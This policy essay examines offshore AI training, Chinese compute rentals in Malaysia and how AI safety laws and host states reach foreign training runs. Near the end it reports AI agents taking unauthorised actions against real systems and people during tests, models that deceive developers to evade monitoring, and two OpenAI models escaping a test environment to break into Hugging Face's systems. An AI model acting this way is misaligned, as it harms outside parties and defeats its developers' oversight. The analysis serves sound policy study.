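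In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of data center capacity is linked to China. These figures do not show how much of that capacity is used for training. A data center counts as linked to China if its owner is Chinese, even when its customers are not, and many customers may be running shopping apps or storing files.

Garcia Herrero reports that the Institute for Progress estimated that chips rented abroad provide 23% of China's total AI computing power in 2026 and could provide 32% in 2027, and that about two-thirds of the rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the underlying quantities as about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including roughly 1 million rented abroad, and a projected 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Rentals would supply more than 40% of the growth from 2026 to 2027.

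The institute's total includes Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips as well as rented ones. *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), also citing the institute's October 2026 report, puts the rented share at 24% and the smuggled share at 22%. The small difference in the rented share is probably due to rounding. The forecast for 2027 assumed that earlier trends would continue, so the November rule has made it outdated. The institute also campaigns for tighter controls, and a large rented share supports its case.

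ChinaTalk used another method and arrived at nearly the same amount of rented compute. Its analyst estimated a range of possible sizes for each known or suspected overseas cluster, based on tender documents and press reports, and added an allowance for unreported clusters. The analyst then ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges and added them up, many thousands of times. The median total was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses and Oracle runs.

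| Source of China's computing power | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

ChinaTalk's rented share is higher than the Institute for Progress's 23% because its total for China is smaller, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The institute's total is for a later date and includes more chips inside China. Both estimate about a million rented H100-equivalents, which is somewhat reassuring, though both probably relied on many of the same press reports.

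*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range of estimates, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

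The upper figure of 9 million is a ceiling, because Chinese companies could rent that many only if almost no other customer in the world rented any. King thinks a number near 670,000 is more likely if the reports are accurate. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because signals are delayed over long distances. This seems mistaken if it refers to the distance from China, which hardly affects training. A reader made the same objection under the article and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The distance between the rented sites matters more. A million H100-equivalents spread over Johor, Japan and elsewhere cannot easily work as one cluster, so the largest single site is a better guide than the total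 to how large a training run a Chinese developer could carry out abroad.

### Were the controls the cause?

American export controls have moved a training run abroad only if the developer would have trained in China had it been allowed to buy the same chips there.

Electricity is an unlikely reason for Chinese developers to train abroad. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, points out that China can generate several times as much electricity as the United States. Data centre buildings were not scarce either. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) described a surplus of sites with weak demand and poorly matched chips, many of them far from the country's technology centres. However, that was before the reported rise in offshore training, and demand has grown a great deal since.

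Suitable chips were much harder to find. China Money Network expects a domestic supply of 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for more than 5 million. The Chinese chips are also slower. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's newest chip and a leading Cambricon chip perform 55% to 75% below the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, says leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint.

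Large-scale training in China is still possible. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, which is in theory enough for the Larkfield run. A developer with access to the whole site could stay in China, but it would have to adapt its software to Huawei's chips and compete with other companies for the capacity.

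Cheap land and power explain the choice of Johor better than they explain the decision to leave China. *Caijing* reports that the data centre capacity under contract in Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Operators could have built there for many reasons, including space and closeness to Singapore. American data centres had the same chips and were open to Chinese customers. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred third countries because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

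Some of the capacity serves overseas customers. Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres to serve cloud customers outside China, according to the *Financial Times*. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, lists laws requiring companies to store data locally among the main drivers of the region's data centre market, which was worth $8.7 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would have rented or built a good deal of capacity there even without chip controls, which is a reason to be careful with the 32% figure. But overseas demand does not explain why they would train models there, since a developer can train in China and send the finished weights to Malaysia.

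Beijing's policy is a stronger rival explanation, especially for 2026. It has increasingly required Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. Tan reports that it gave a lukewarm response to the American offer of H200s, and China Money Network adds that Chinese regulators are questioning whether companies need some of the less powerful Nvidia chips they have ordered. If a company in Shanghai has no H200s today, either government could be the reason. If Beijing keeps foreign chips out, Chinese developers will have a reason to rent abroad even if Washington lifts its controls. The cause is clearer for Blackwell chips, because Washington's default is to refuse applications to export them to China, whatever Beijing wants.

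The timing partly supports the view that US export controls pushed Chinese training abroad. Offshore training reportedly increased after the United States restricted the H20, but the H20 is much better at running models for users than at training them. The restriction may have affected training indirectly, if developers had to use their better chips to serve users and had fewer left to train new models. Nvidia was also shipping large numbers of Blackwells throughout 2025, and some developers would probably have gone abroad to rent them even if they could still have bought H20s in China.

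DeepSeek, which had enough Nvidia chips from before the bans, reportedly kept training its models in China. That is what we would expect if a chip shortage was driving the other companies abroad. But DeepSeek is only one company, and its partnership with Huawei gave it another reason to stay.

Chinese data law, by contrast, discourages companies from training abroad. Industry sources told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models in China when using a local client's data. Some training that might otherwise have gone to Malaysia has presumably stayed in China as a result.

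Developers' difficulties since the November rule also suggest that they cannot easily replace foreign chips. 정 reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu is struggling to finish GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad. Moonshot has an interest in stressing the harm, but its claim is consistent with the shortage that Chinese companies described before the rule.

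There is good evidence that American export controls caused some training to leave China in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much. Since then, Beijing's policy has probably become a second cause.

### Chips, not lax safety rules

These moves are poor evidence that developers seek lenient safety law. A developer trying to avoid safety rules would move after a government tightened them, and would choose a country with weaker ones. The reported rise in Chinese offshore training followed a limit on chips. The companies have also rented from a Japanese provider, and Garcia Herrero notes that the November rule might cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland, where the EU's AI Act applies. The AI safety laws of these places have little in common, but companies there could lawfully buy the chips.

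The two motives would also lead developers to respond differently to new laws. Developers such as Yunqiao would have much less reason to train in Malaysia if Washington and Beijing both allowed Blackwell chips into Chinese data centres. If Malaysia passed a strict AI safety law, they would probably keep training there for as long as they could not get the chips at home.

Lawful rental may still count as regulatory arbitrage. Rental from a non-Chinese operator usually met two of the criteria in Yew and colleagues' test, since it complied with the letter of the law and benefited the firm. It is harder to judge whether it also ran against the law's intent, because BIS wanted to keep China from training advanced AI on American chips, but two administrations knew about the rentals for years and allowed them.

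## Does training abroad let a developer escape AI safety law?

Training a model abroad does not by itself exempt a developer from the main AI safety laws, because most of them apply to companies that offer a model in a territory, wherever they trained it. These laws apply much less to a model that a company keeps for its own use, and they do not let regulators enter a data centre in another country.

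Merbau, an invented company, is headquartered in Singapore and has annual revenue of $2 billion. It trains a model in Malaysia using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco.

### What brings Merbau under each law

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, as Merbau does by selling to customers in Paris. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", so Merbau must test its model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Training in Europe does not trigger these duties, so Merbau would have none of them if it trained in Finland and sold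 only in San Francisco.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), on a legislation-tracking site, gives the full text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. The definition doesn't mention where the model is trained or whether the developer has customers in California. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a safety summary with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days.

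Read literally, SB 53 would cover Merbau even if it had no connection with California. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, so a court would probably look for a connection. The San Francisco sales provide one. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raised nearly all those pigs in other states. That precedent would help California set conditions on a model from Malaysia.

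New York's RAISE Act is largely modelled on SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill limits the law to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit. It suggests that the limit could protect New York's law against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' interference with interstate trade. Merbau could stay outside the law by blocking users in New York.

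Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and from January 2028 must publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the statement only from companies that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in Illinois. The safety plan and audit requirements have no such limit, so they resemble California's.

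South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its risk-management duties for the most powerful AI systems start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those offered from abroad. They mainly concern prohibited content, training data and security reviews, and contain little on catastrophic risk. Yunqiao, the hypothetical Hangzhou developer from the discussion of export controls, would have to follow the Chinese rules when it brought a model home from Johor to serve Chinese users.

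| Law | What brings a developer under it | Does the place of training matter? | Is Merbau covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering the model in the EU | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in New York | Only if it is New York | If New Yorkers can use the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York for the disclosure statement, to California for other duties | Only if it is Illinois, and only for the statement | Probably, in part |
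| South Korea | Affecting the Korean market or users | Probably not | Not without Korean users |
| China | Serving the public in mainland China | No | No |

Moving a training run could therefore change whether New York's RAISE Act applies. A run in Buffalo would bring a model under the Act even if nobody in the state could buy it. A run in Malaysia would not, but the company would also have to keep its New York engineers off the project, because the law covers models developed "in part" in the state.

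### A model that stays inside the company

Now suppose that Merbau sells nothing and uses the model only in Singapore, to design better models.

The EU AI Act would probably not apply to a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not clearly do that. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal use an open question and sets out arguments on both sides.

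Under recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, including for the company's own use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that the recital would cover most models in regular internal use, because a company normally has to connect a model to tools and internal software before staff can work with it.

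That argument is probably too broad. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly mentions models used for "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that screens every answer Merbau sends to its Paris customers would seem to fit that description, but one that runs experiments for a future product might not. Merbau also has a simpler defence, because the Act's definition refers to own use in the Union and Merbau's researchers are in Singapore.

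SB 53 deals with internal use much more directly. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York has a similar duty, but a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

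Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in these duties. Both states require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The regulator receives summaries without the underlying test results, so it can do little to check them. A company can also keep changing an internal model after assessing it. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March the model may be able to do much more, although the company judged each change too small to report.

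The revenue threshold opens another gap. If Merbau sells nothing, it is a large developer only if its affiliates bring in the $500 million in revenue. Otherwise, it doesn't have to publish a safety plan or send California summaries of internal risks. It would still have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Few companies could pay for a frontier training run without selling anything. A government, a very rich investor or a profitable parent company could fund one, though the parent's revenue would count toward SB 53's revenue threshold. More commonly, a company sells one model while using a stronger, unreleased one. Merbau could sell its current model to customers in Paris and spend months using the next one in Singapore. The EU duties would clearly apply to the current model, but perhaps not yet to the unreleased one.

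### Published weights

If Merbau instead puts its weights on the internet for anyone to download, it comes under more laws. Making a model available free of charge can still count as placing it on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines cover exemptions for open-source models (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025), which remove some paperwork but do not apply to models with systemic risk, such as Merbau's. In California, "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so Merbau would need to publish its safety summary by the time it releases the weights.

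These duties have little effect once the weights have spread. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and Merbau could delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. Someone who removes the model's safeguards in a third country may have no duty under any of the six laws.

The companies that offer the model to users mostly do not inherit Merbau's duties. Under New York's law, a company that only hosts someone else's model or builds applications on it is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under China's rules, by contrast, whoever offers a service to the Chinese public has to comply, even if another company trained the model.

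A licence that excludes Europe, like Meta's for its Llama 3.2 image models, does not keep a model out of Europe if Europeans can still use products built with it. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU can count as the model's provider. That company would then have to assess the risks of a model it did not train, possibly without access to the training records.

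### A headquarters in California

Moving Merbau's headquarters to San Francisco would make SB 53 easier for California to enforce, but it would hardly change the company's duties, because the law does not mention headquarters. The attorney general could sue Merbau in its home state, obtain documents there and collect a penalty from assets within California's reach. The constitutional objection would also be much weaker. If Merbau used a model only internally, it would still owe California its summaries as long as its revenue was high enough, even if every chip was in Malaysia.

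The company's own staff are another source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against punishment covers only the developer's own employees. Many people at the Malaysian site would work for the data centre's owner, so they would not be protected if they noticed a security breach and reported it.

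Penalties are low compared with the cost of training. In California they reach $1 million per violation, roughly what the 100-megawatt site in *The Compute Coalition* would lose by opening half a day late. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations, and South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for Merbau would be $60 million. The American penalties are too small to justify moving a data centre, and a developer that moved one would still be subject to them.

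### Is access to the market enough?

There is a good case that regulators need not worry much about developers relocating their training. Frontier training costs so much that nearly every developer outside China wants American and European customers, and selling to them brings a developer under their laws wherever it trains. State laws also have similar requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, so a company can do most of the compliance work once.

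It is less clear that a rule in one market improves the model everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give the full safety documents only to European customers, which costs little because the model is already finished. Iradukunda argued earlier that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with the safety of the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be too expensive. Christoph accepts that frontier models may become an exception if the rules require changes to the model.

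Each argument seems right about different duties. Merbau is unlikely to train a second, less safe model for Brazil, so a safeguard it builds into the model for Paris may well protect people in São Paulo too. But it could easily publish less information in Brazil, or switch off a filter that sits outside the model.

Rules that depend on market access do little to prevent harm that occurs before a sale. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Although these events occurred during testing rather than training, they show that a model can affect outsiders before any customer uses it. Companies also use models internally with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe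 "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or start training runs.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights or loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. If someone copied Merbau's weights from the Malaysian site, Merbau would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt as a result. However, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions.

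Market-based laws therefore largely stop developers from avoiding duties on a product by moving training abroad. These laws are weak before a model is released, whether it is trained in Texas or in Malaysia. Moving abroad adds a practical problem because the authorities with an interest in the model can no longer enter the building where it is trained.

### Jurisdiction without inspectors

A state may apply its law to a foreign company, but it cannot send officials to search a building abroad without the host country's consent. The European Commission can ask Merbau for documents and test its model remotely. If Merbau refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's sale in the EU. But the Commission cannot search the data centre in Malaysia, require technicians there to answer questions or order the operator to switch off the chips.

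American state officials would lack some of these powers even over training runs in their own state. California's SB 53 provides for reports and civil penalties, but not routine inspections or orders to halt a training run. A run in Fresno would be easier to investigate than one in Malaysia because a California court could order people to appear and hand over documents. But the state's attorney general could not use SB 53 to stop either run just because it looked dangerous.

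Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with nuclear power in the United States, where federal inspectors work at the plants and can monitor data in real time. AI regulators depend mostly on what companies choose to tell them. An official may need to know how much computation a company used before demanding information from it, but the company is the one that has that figure. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to learn that a secret model existed.

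Registration helps a little, because New York and Illinois require large developers to identify themselves, their main owners and their contact people. Developers must also list their head office and their offices in the state, but not the data centres where they trained their models.

The Illinois audit may give outsiders their best access to a foreign site. From 2028, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may limit that access to its own premises. Merbau could invite an auditor to Malaysia without a treaty, because the visit would be part of a private contract. But the auditor checks whether Merbau has followed the law and its own procedures, not whether a training run is safe. Merbau also pays the auditor, although the engrossed bill forbids payment that depends on the result.

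### What host states require and what they know

Only Malaysia could lawfully send officials into Merbau's data centre without asking another government. It would need a reason to do so under Malaysian law and enough information to know what to look for.

Malaysia published voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics in 2024, and its government later announced that it would bring a binding AI bill to parliament in 2026. Unless such a law covers training runs, officials have to rely on ordinary rules about buildings, electricity, imports and crime. Comparable countries also require little. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including Malaysia, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law by July 2026.

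| Place | What Schwab and colleagues found for model developers |
|---|---|
| EU, including France and Germany | Binding risk assessment and testing for models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | Binding risk-management duties |
| Japan | Guidance, and test requirements for suppliers to the government |
| Singapore | Detailed testing guides that do not bind anyone |
| United Kingdom | A public institute that tests models companies choose to submit |
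| Canada | More public testing capacity, and a voluntary code |
| United Arab Emirates | Advisory principles, and guidance for financial firms |

These rules mostly cover models and their use, not training on a country's soil. Even the EU's binding duties depend on a model being offered in the European market, so a host state such as Finland could not use them against a model that was never offered there. In the example, Singapore is Merbau's home state and could regulate the whole project, including the work in Malaysia, but its testing guides are voluntary.

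South Korea's position is a little uncertain. Schwab and colleagues conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean act as binding. The wording of Article 30 may explain the difference, since it asks companies to make an effort to have certain high-impact systems checked. Korea's separate duty to manage the risks of very large models is more clearly binding.

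Schwab and colleagues coded legal texts and did not observe what governments do. This matters most for Japan, where an expert they interviewed said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A foreign developer renting chips in Osaka for a few months might feel less pressure than a Japanese company that deals with the same ministry every year.

The study also underestimates host states' power by assuming that a country without a frontier developer must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it can neither license nor tax. Malaysia cannot license Merbau's research in Singapore, but it can license the building, tax its owner and refuse it electricity. It would, however, be using these powers with little knowledge of the model.

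A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide from the host state. The electricity supplier knows the site uses well over 100 megawatts, planning officials have the drawings, and customs officers may have records of the chips. The data centre's operator knows much more, including who rents the chips, how many and for how long. But none of them can tell from this information whether Merbau's model could help someone build a biological weapon. The operator may not even know whether the customer is training one large model or running many smaller jobs.

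After a 2025 report that Chinese engineers had come to Malaysia to train a model, the government said it was checking the story. This reply suggests that it had no register of training runs to consult. The evidence is slight, because the government may have known something already and wanted to establish the facts before speaking.

More information would not necessarily lead a host state to oversee training strictly. The state earns tax, investment and electricity revenue from the site, while a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. If Malaysia drove Merbau away, it would bear much of the cost but receive only part of the safety benefit. But Malaysia has its own reasons to care about stolen weights or a cyberattack launched from its territory, and an operator that ignored an order could lose its power supply.

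### Data embassies

Some host states want to attract foreign customers by giving up part of their control. A "data embassy" is a data centre, or part of one, where a foreign country's law protects or governs the data. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to create the best-known one. Estonia keeps backup copies of government records there so that the state can keep running if an attack destroys its computers at home. Luxembourg officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

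Other laws extend the idea to companies. Under a 2018 Bahraini law, a foreign cloud customer's data can remain subject to the law of the customer's home country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that goes further and describes three kinds of hub. In a "private" hub, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use. In an "extended" hub, an operator would run the data centre under a foreign country's law. In a "virtual" hub, a foreign country's law would govern the customers' content at an ordinary provider's site.

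If Merbau trained in a Saudi hub under Singaporean law, Saudi Arabia would have given up some of its authority over the site, and Singapore has no binding rule on frontier training that would apply instead. Singapore's general laws, such as those on hacking and personal data, would apply, but Merbau would face less AI oversight than one might expect from the phrase "under Singaporean law".

A hub under a stricter law could have the opposite effect. If France were the guest country and its agreement with Saudi Arabia gave French or EU officials the right to enter, they could inspect a site that would otherwise be closed to them. Even if French law applied to the building, the AI Act's duties would still start only when the company placed a model on the EU market, so the two governments would have to add duties for the training itself.

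California's rules would not automatically apply to an American hub either. The guest country would be the United States, which has no federal law like SB 53, and whether California's rules applied would still depend on the company's own links with the state.

The Saudi draft leaves room for such arrangements, but it appeals to customers mainly because it would keep the host from accessing their data. A safety regulator would need the right to enter facilities where many companies would be renting space in order to keep officials out.

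## Does the threat to leave weaken rules even if nobody leaves?

If a legislature softens a law because it believes developers would otherwise leave, the possibility of relocation has weakened oversight even though no training run has moved. Governments sometimes act on this fear, but they usually have other reasons too, and many of the warnings they hear are not about training runs.

### How a bluff can work

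Suppose Larkfield, the invented London developer, trains its models in Britain after all, and Parliament is considering a safety law for all training there. The full law would cost Larkfield $60 million and a softer version $20 million. Larkfield would leave if moving cost less than complying. Larkfield knows whether moving would cost $40 million or $100 million, but the government does not.

The government values the full law's safety benefit at $50 million and the softer law's at $25 million. If Larkfield left, Britain would lose $200 million in tax and investment.

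| | Moving costs Larkfield $40 million | Moving costs Larkfield $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full law | Larkfield leaves; Britain loses $200 million | Larkfield stays; Britain gains $50 million |
| Softer law | Larkfield stays; Britain gains $25 million | Larkfield stays; Britain gains $25 million |

If *p* is the probability that moving is cheap, the full law is worth 50 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* million dollars on average. That equals the softer law's $25 million when *p* is 10%, so the government does better with the softer law if it thinks the chance that Larkfield would leave is higher than that.

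Larkfield will threaten to leave whether moving is cheap or expensive. The softer law saves it $20 million if moving is cheap and $40 million if moving is expensive, so it gains more when it is bluffing. A threat costs almost nothing, so the government learns little from it. The government would learn more if Larkfield signed a long lease abroad, which a bluffing company would not want to pay for.

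The government can also judge the threat by what the law covers. If the law applied to every model sold in Britain, Larkfield would save nothing by training elsewhere. It would have to threaten to give up its British customers, which would make sense only if complying cost more than the profit they bring in.

A developer that has not yet chosen a site can go elsewhere at little cost, so a warning that it will not build in Britain is fairly believable. Once it has spent billions on a campus there, a threat to leave is much less believable, at least until the chips need replacing.

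### States that compete and firms that exploit it

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold extend this kind of reasoning to many governments and companies. In their model, a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or enforce harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also leave the market. Countries compete for AI investment, and companies play them off against each other.

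If governments tolerate differences between their laws, companies can shop for the most lenient one, but if every country insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose the savings of scale. Common rules would avoid both problems, but governments struggle to agree on them when national security is involved. Lancieri expects attempts at harmonisation to centre on groups of countries with similar interests.

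The historical examples are mostly about access to markets. Competition authorities made their merger reviews more similar because a single country could block a worldwide merger at great cost. Lancieri and colleagues write that Google and Meta gave up the Chinese market rather than accept censorship, although China had blocked Facebook in 2009. Neither case involved a company moving production to a country with weaker rules.

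Their example of Ireland's privacy regulator better illustrates how the threat to leave could weaken rules. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies and has a lot to lose if they leave. Lancieri and colleagues say the companies captured the regulator and so prevented enforcement of the GDPR. That is too strong, since the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but it had originally proposed no fine and was overruled by the board of European privacy regulators. A host state may well be lenient towards companies it wants to keep, and a joint authority can correct some of that leniency.

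Lancieri and colleagues also suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order, which began rolling back federal AI safety measures, may have invited companies to shift operations to the United States. Such a shift would be hard to detect because most frontier developers were already there.

### The case against giving way

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules for benefits that never arrive. Abiri disputes the assumptions that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down significantly, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public chatbot ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025.

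The second assumption matters most for relocation, because a rule that puts little burden on companies gives them no reason to leave. Abiri points to Britain's financial regulator, which lets selected firms test products under supervision. Those firms received approval 40% faster than usual, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process.

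These figures show that a well-run regulator is better than a slow one, but they don't show that regulation costs nothing. The British regulator chose which firms could take part, and investors might have preferred those firms anyway. The American figures compare faster drug reviews with slower ones, not with no review at all. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

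In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, lists regulatory arbitrage among China's advantages. He argues that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would slow down only the Americans. Abiri also reports that OpenAI warned in this submission that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but Lehane's argument does not involve anyone relocating.

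According to Abiri, Anthropic warned in its own submission that American developers might have to move overseas if the United States did not meet their energy needs. A government could respond to that warning by speeding up grid connections, without changing any safety law.

### What OpenAI told the British government

OpenAI's response to Britain's copyright consultation makes a claim much closer to the one Abiri describes. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) says companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex and expensive requirements would give developers "incentives to train models elsewhere". The response also says British planning rules and energy costs would have to be competitive.

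OpenAI warns that investment might never come to Britain, which is more believable than a threat to leave. It does not say that it would move a training run out of the country, and there is no sign that it had a frontier run there to move. It adds that a restrictive copyright law would make it difficult to expand its small British research staff.

The submission is less convincing on the United States. OpenAI says it was able to invest in Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project, because American law has exceptions such as fair use. But the company committed to the project before any American court had ruled on fair use in training a generative model.

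The British government did not give OpenAI the broad copyright exception it wanted. Woollacott's *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright* quotes a minister promising MPs that any change would give creators more control and more pay. Musicians and publishers lobbied hard against the exception, and the government later backed away even from its own narrower proposal.

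Britain seems to have conceded more on AI safety. Abiri acknowledges that ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill partly because they worried that overly prescriptive rules could deter investment. Press reports at the time said they also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. This is probably the clearest example of fear about investment delaying an AI law, though that fear was not the only motive and was not specifically about training runs.

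### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

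OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and warned that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

None of these warnings was about moving training. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed little, since OpenAI, like many American companies, was already incorporated in Delaware. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. A developer could have avoided it only by giving up one of the world's richest markets.

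Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention companies leaving, but he opened by boasting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He had also said at a technology conference that month that California dominated AI and should keep its lead. Fear of losing the industry may have contributed to the veto, but the objection to regulating by size is serious in its own right. Senator Wiener's office responded that the veto left developers with no binding federal or state restrictions.

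A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on transparency and reporting and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened that bill too after lobbying by the technology industry.

No developer has publicly left California or withheld a model there because of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by extending it to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Two of its models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI may have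 wanted to repair its reputation or bind its rivals to the same rules, but a company preparing to leave would have had little reason to ask for a stricter law.

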